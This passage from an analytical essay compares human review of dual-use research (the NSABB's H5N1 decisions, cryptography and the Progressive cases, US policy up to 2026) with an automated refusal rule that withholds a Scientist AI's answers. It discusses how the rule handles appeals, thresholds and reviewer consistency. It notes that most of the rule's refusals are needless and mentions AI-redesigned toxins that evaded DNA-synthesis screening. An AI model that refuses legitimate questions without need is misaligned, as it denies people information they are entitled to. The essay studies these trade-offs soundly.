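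In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. Its main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. The board had never made such a recommendation before. It wanted the journals to print the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) called this advice non-binding and added that the government was working on a secure way to share the details with people who had a legitimate need for them.

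The board announced that the harm exceeded the benefits, but put no number on either. Experts did not even agree on how deadly the natural H5N1 virus was. By January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them fatal (59%). *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes the dispute over that figure. The virologist Peter Palese thought it was too high because hospitals see only the severe cases, while two other researchers defended a range of 30% to 80%.

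Early in 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but it lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. At a World Health Organization meeting that February, the two teams presented unpublished data and clarified their results. Both then revised their manuscripts.

The board met again in private on 29 and 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that members questioned Fouchier and Kawaoka, consulted flu experts, health officials, journal editors and security specialists, and received a classified briefing. They presumed that findings should be published, and would restrict one only if someone could directly misuse it to create a significant and near-term risk, or if the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it.

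All 18 voting members recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's, on condition that he first made some scientific clarifications.

| Question about Fouchier's paper | Twelve members | Six members |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse it soon? | No. The altered virus did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. | Yes. It appeared to spread between ferrets and to be as harmful as the natural virus. |
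| Would it help public health soon? | It might improve the monitoring of flu viruses and decisions about vaccines. | Probably not. Monitoring was too slow to catch a fast-spreading strain, and these mutations might distract from more important ones. |

The majority also feared that other countries would think the United States was hiding useful health information and stop cooperating. In April the NIH director, Francis Collins, announced that he and the US health secretary accepted the advice. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) gave the value for monitoring and the low risk of direct misuse as the reasons. The Dutch government reviewed Fouchier's paper separately and granted him an export licence. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

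Several things had changed since December, so we cannot tell which reversed the decision. The board had new evidence about the virus in nature and was reading different manuscripts. It also still lacked the secure channel that NIH had promised. In its March report, the board called for one again and mentioned unsolved legal problems. Without such a channel, cutting the details would have kept them from health officials in the countries where H5N1 was circulating.

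The refusal rule would have combined the members' opinions differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is "within ten years, someone deliberately releases a pandemic flu virus", and everyone puts its chance at 1 in 100,000 if Fouchier's paper stays unpublished. The twelve think publication raises it to 1.2 in 100,000, and the six think it raises it to 4 in 100,000. A Predictor that weighted all 18 opinions equally would estimate 2.1 in 100,000, a log-odds rise of 0.76. With the trigger threshold at 0.69, the policy layer would withhold the paper even though two thirds of the members would release it, because an average, unlike a vote, reflects how large a risk the six see.

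### Codes, the hydrogen bomb and redesigned toxins

Some reviewers in other fields have had more power than the NSABB, and others less. In the late 1970s university researchers began publishing work on cryptography, which mostly governments had worked on until then. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, worried that these papers would help foreign governments. In 1978 the US government put a secrecy order on a patent application by the computer scientist George Davida, then lifted it after protests.

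A study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed a milder arrangement in 1981. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA before publication but could refuse any changes the agency requested. An advisory committee with members from outside the agency would consider disputes. Davida, a member of the study group, dissented because he thought that even voluntary restraint would do more harm than good. A voluntary scheme restrains only authors who are willing to cooperate, whereas a policy layer applies to everyone who asks the system a question but does nothing about other sources.

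In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had pieced the article together from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren did not think the article would let a reader build a bomb, but he issued an injunction because it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom, while wrongly ruling against the government could contribute to nuclear war.

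The magazine appealed. That September, before the appeal was decided, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur researcher that covered much the same ground. The government dropped the case, and the article came out in November. Warren had asked how much the article would add to what a country could find out anyway, and after the Madison letter it added almost nothing. The refusal rule applies roughly the same test.

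A study published in *Science* in October 2025 used a secure channel for sharing sensitive details, which the NSABB had lacked. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, with colleagues from industry and research organisations, showed that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the screening software used by DNA-synthesis companies sometimes missed them. They worked with the companies on better software before publishing. The article describes the weakness and the repair, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, holds the sensitive data and code. Its reviewers check who is applying for access and why, and successful applicants sign a usage agreement. The material is sorted into tiers by how dangerous it is, and it can be released once it no longer poses a risk.

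### US rules on dangerous biology

The day before the NSABB reversed itself, the US government issued its first general policy on "dual-use" research, meaning research that could do harm as well as good. The government has replaced or extended that policy several times since.

| Year | Main change |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Agencies must regularly review the research they fund on 15 listed pathogens and toxins |
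| 2014 | Universities and other institutions get review duties of their own |
| 2017 | The government adds guidance on funding work that could create potential pandemic pathogens |
| 2024 | One policy merges these rules, to take effect on 6 May 2025 |
| May 2025 | An executive order calls for a replacement and suspends some research in the meantime |
| July 2026 | The new policy bans federal funding for one class of experiments |

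The executive order came the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. According to a University of Maine summary, NIH applied the order by ending support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, in countries of concern and countries with poor oversight. It suspended such research everywhere else.

The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, but they took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) no longer uses a list of pathogens and covers any biological agent. It bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, if the result could do serious damage to society. If research only "could potentially" have such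 an outcome, agencies may fund it after a review.

The lead scientist begins the review by attesting in writing whether the project might fall under the policy. If it might, she and a local committee of at least five experts analyse its risks and benefits. A single national body then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, within 90 days where practicable. It may also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists attested that the policy did not apply. An institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years over a false attestation.

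The rules govern funding and have little effect on what people may publish or ask. Journals "should consider" their own review procedures. Purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, is allowed unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Most answers from a Scientist AI would therefore fall outside the policy, although a proposal to make something the system had designed would be covered. The rules don't ban privately funded research either. The law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in November that a working group would look into further laws.

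The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, said the policy could turn out too lax or too strict in practice. His remark comes second-hand from *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese magazine article republished by 虎嗅网. The same article reports that 40 projects have remained suspended since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics in the article point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

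The suspensions continue until agencies have issued guidance and the national body exists. The body was due by 18 October 2026 and the guidance for institutions by 17 November, though another passage of the policy gives agencies until January. As of early December, neither is known to be in place. NIH is also rewriting its general laboratory-safety rules, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend them to all biological hazards and to strengthen local safety committees.

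### What an automated rule could borrow

Two groups within the NSABB applied the same written criterion, whether the Fouchier paper was "immediately enabling", and reached opposite answers because they disagreed about the virus. The criterion still helped because outsiders could see exactly what the disagreement was about. An operator who publishes H and α would get the same benefit.

The operator could also be more precise than the 2026 policy, under which research has "the potential" for a bad outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is "technically possible, but highly unlikely" does not count. Suppose one reviewer takes "non-trivial" to mean at least 1%, and another takes it to mean at least 10%. They would disagree about whether a project with a 5% chance of a bad outcome needs review, even though they agree about the science. With a numerical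 threshold, they could disagree only about the probability estimate.

The bird flu case and the protein study both suggest that options between publishing and refusing should exist before anyone needs them. The NSABB recommended redaction in December 2011 expecting a secure channel for sharing the details, but the channel wasn't ready in time. A policy layer that returns "noprediction" to an ornithologist leaves her, like the health officials in the bird flu case, without a way to get the details she needs. Operators could set up an arrangement like the protein study's, with an outside organisation that checks applicants, a signed agreement, and separate access tiers for locations given to the district, the valley or the ledge. This would need funding, and the reliability of the checks would depend on the people doing them.

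Fouchier and Kawaoka had something close to an appeal, in which they explained their results to the people who had ruled against them, corrected misunderstandings and got a second decision. The 2026 policy describes no appeal for a scientist whose project the national body rejects, and the refusal rule of Bengio and colleagues has none. Human reviewers could handle appeals against an automated system's refusals if few people appealed. In the example of a million questions, the layer withheld 10,098 answers at a threshold of 0.93. If one in 50 of those askers appealed, reviewers would get about 200 cases. Nearly all of the refusals were needless, so most appeals would deserve to succeed, and reviewers who got used to granting them might also grant the one from an egg collector.

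Reasons for withholding are harder to disclose because they can reveal sensitive information. The NSABB could publish both the majority's and the minority's reasons because Fouchier had already announced the dangerous result. If the layer gave the risk of theft as its reason for withholding an answer, the collector would know that there is a nest. Under the 2026 policy, the national body publishes a yearly report on its recommendations but leaves out sensitive details, which is a workable compromise. Operators could do the same and show the full record of estimates only to an auditor.

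The 2026 policy also has a fast route that can produce a decision within 30 days. It is open only to research needed for a declared emergency or national security, and the head of an agency must request it. A researcher therefore cannot open it by claiming an emergency, which is the safeguard needed in the epidemic example.

Reviewers also changed their minds when the facts changed, but a policy layer's decisions will not change unless someone updates the system. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, so if an atlas prints the nest's location next month, the layer will keep refusing until the operators add the atlas to the context or retrain the Predictor. They could keep a list of withheld questions and ask them again after each update. A review date would also help, because temporary restrictions tend to last longer than planned. The flu researchers' 60-day pause lasted eight months,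 and scientists whose projects NIH suspended in 2025 are still waiting.

### Scale, probabilities and consistency

The NSABB spent two days on two papers. If its 18 voting members worked eight hours a day, they spent 144 hours per paper, not counting the first review. At this rate, reviewing the 10,098 withheld answers in the example would take about 1.45 million hours, or more than 700 people working for a year. Committees can therefore handle appeals and set policy, but they can't replace the estimate of harm. They also get information that a policy layer does not. The board's members could question the authors, who were named and had careers to lose, and they heard classified evidence that probably would not be in a Predictor's training data.

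Committees rarely state probabilities, which makes it hard to learn from their record. The NSABB's majority thought the paper did "not appear" to enable near-term misuse. No misuse of either paper is known in the 14 years since, but even a 1% chance of misuse each year would leave an 87% chance of no misuse over that period. If each member's probability estimate had been recorded from the start, as a Predictor's would be, researchers could at least have compared the estimates and, over many cases, checked them against smaller events such as accidents or failed attempts.

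No known study has directly measured how consistently different committees judge the risk of misuse. The 12-6 vote is the best clue, because all 18 people had read the same manuscript and heard the same briefings. Suppose each reviewer on such a case independently has a one-in-three chance of voting to withhold. A panel of five, the minimum size for a local committee under the 2026 policy, would then vote to withhold 21% of the time, and two such panels would reach opposite decisions on the same paper about a third of the time. This was a hard case, and panels would agree far more often on easy ones.

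Research on grant review gives similar reasons for caution. In an experiment reported in 2018, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 grant applications under a procedure modelled on NIH's, and found no agreement among reviewers about the quality of the same application. NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the applications may have differed little in quality. The reviewers were also judging merit, not danger.

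Under the 2026 policy, the White House science office may check a sample of projects for consistency between agencies. It could learn more by sending the same project to several local committees without telling them that others are reviewing it. Operators of a policy layer would need the same kind of experiment, because the methods for limiting missed harms depend on experts, such as the wardens in the eagle district, who label test questions as dangerous or harmless. If two wardens disagree about a third of the difficult questions, a promise to release at most 1% of the "dangerous" answers means something different depending on which warden labelled the questions.
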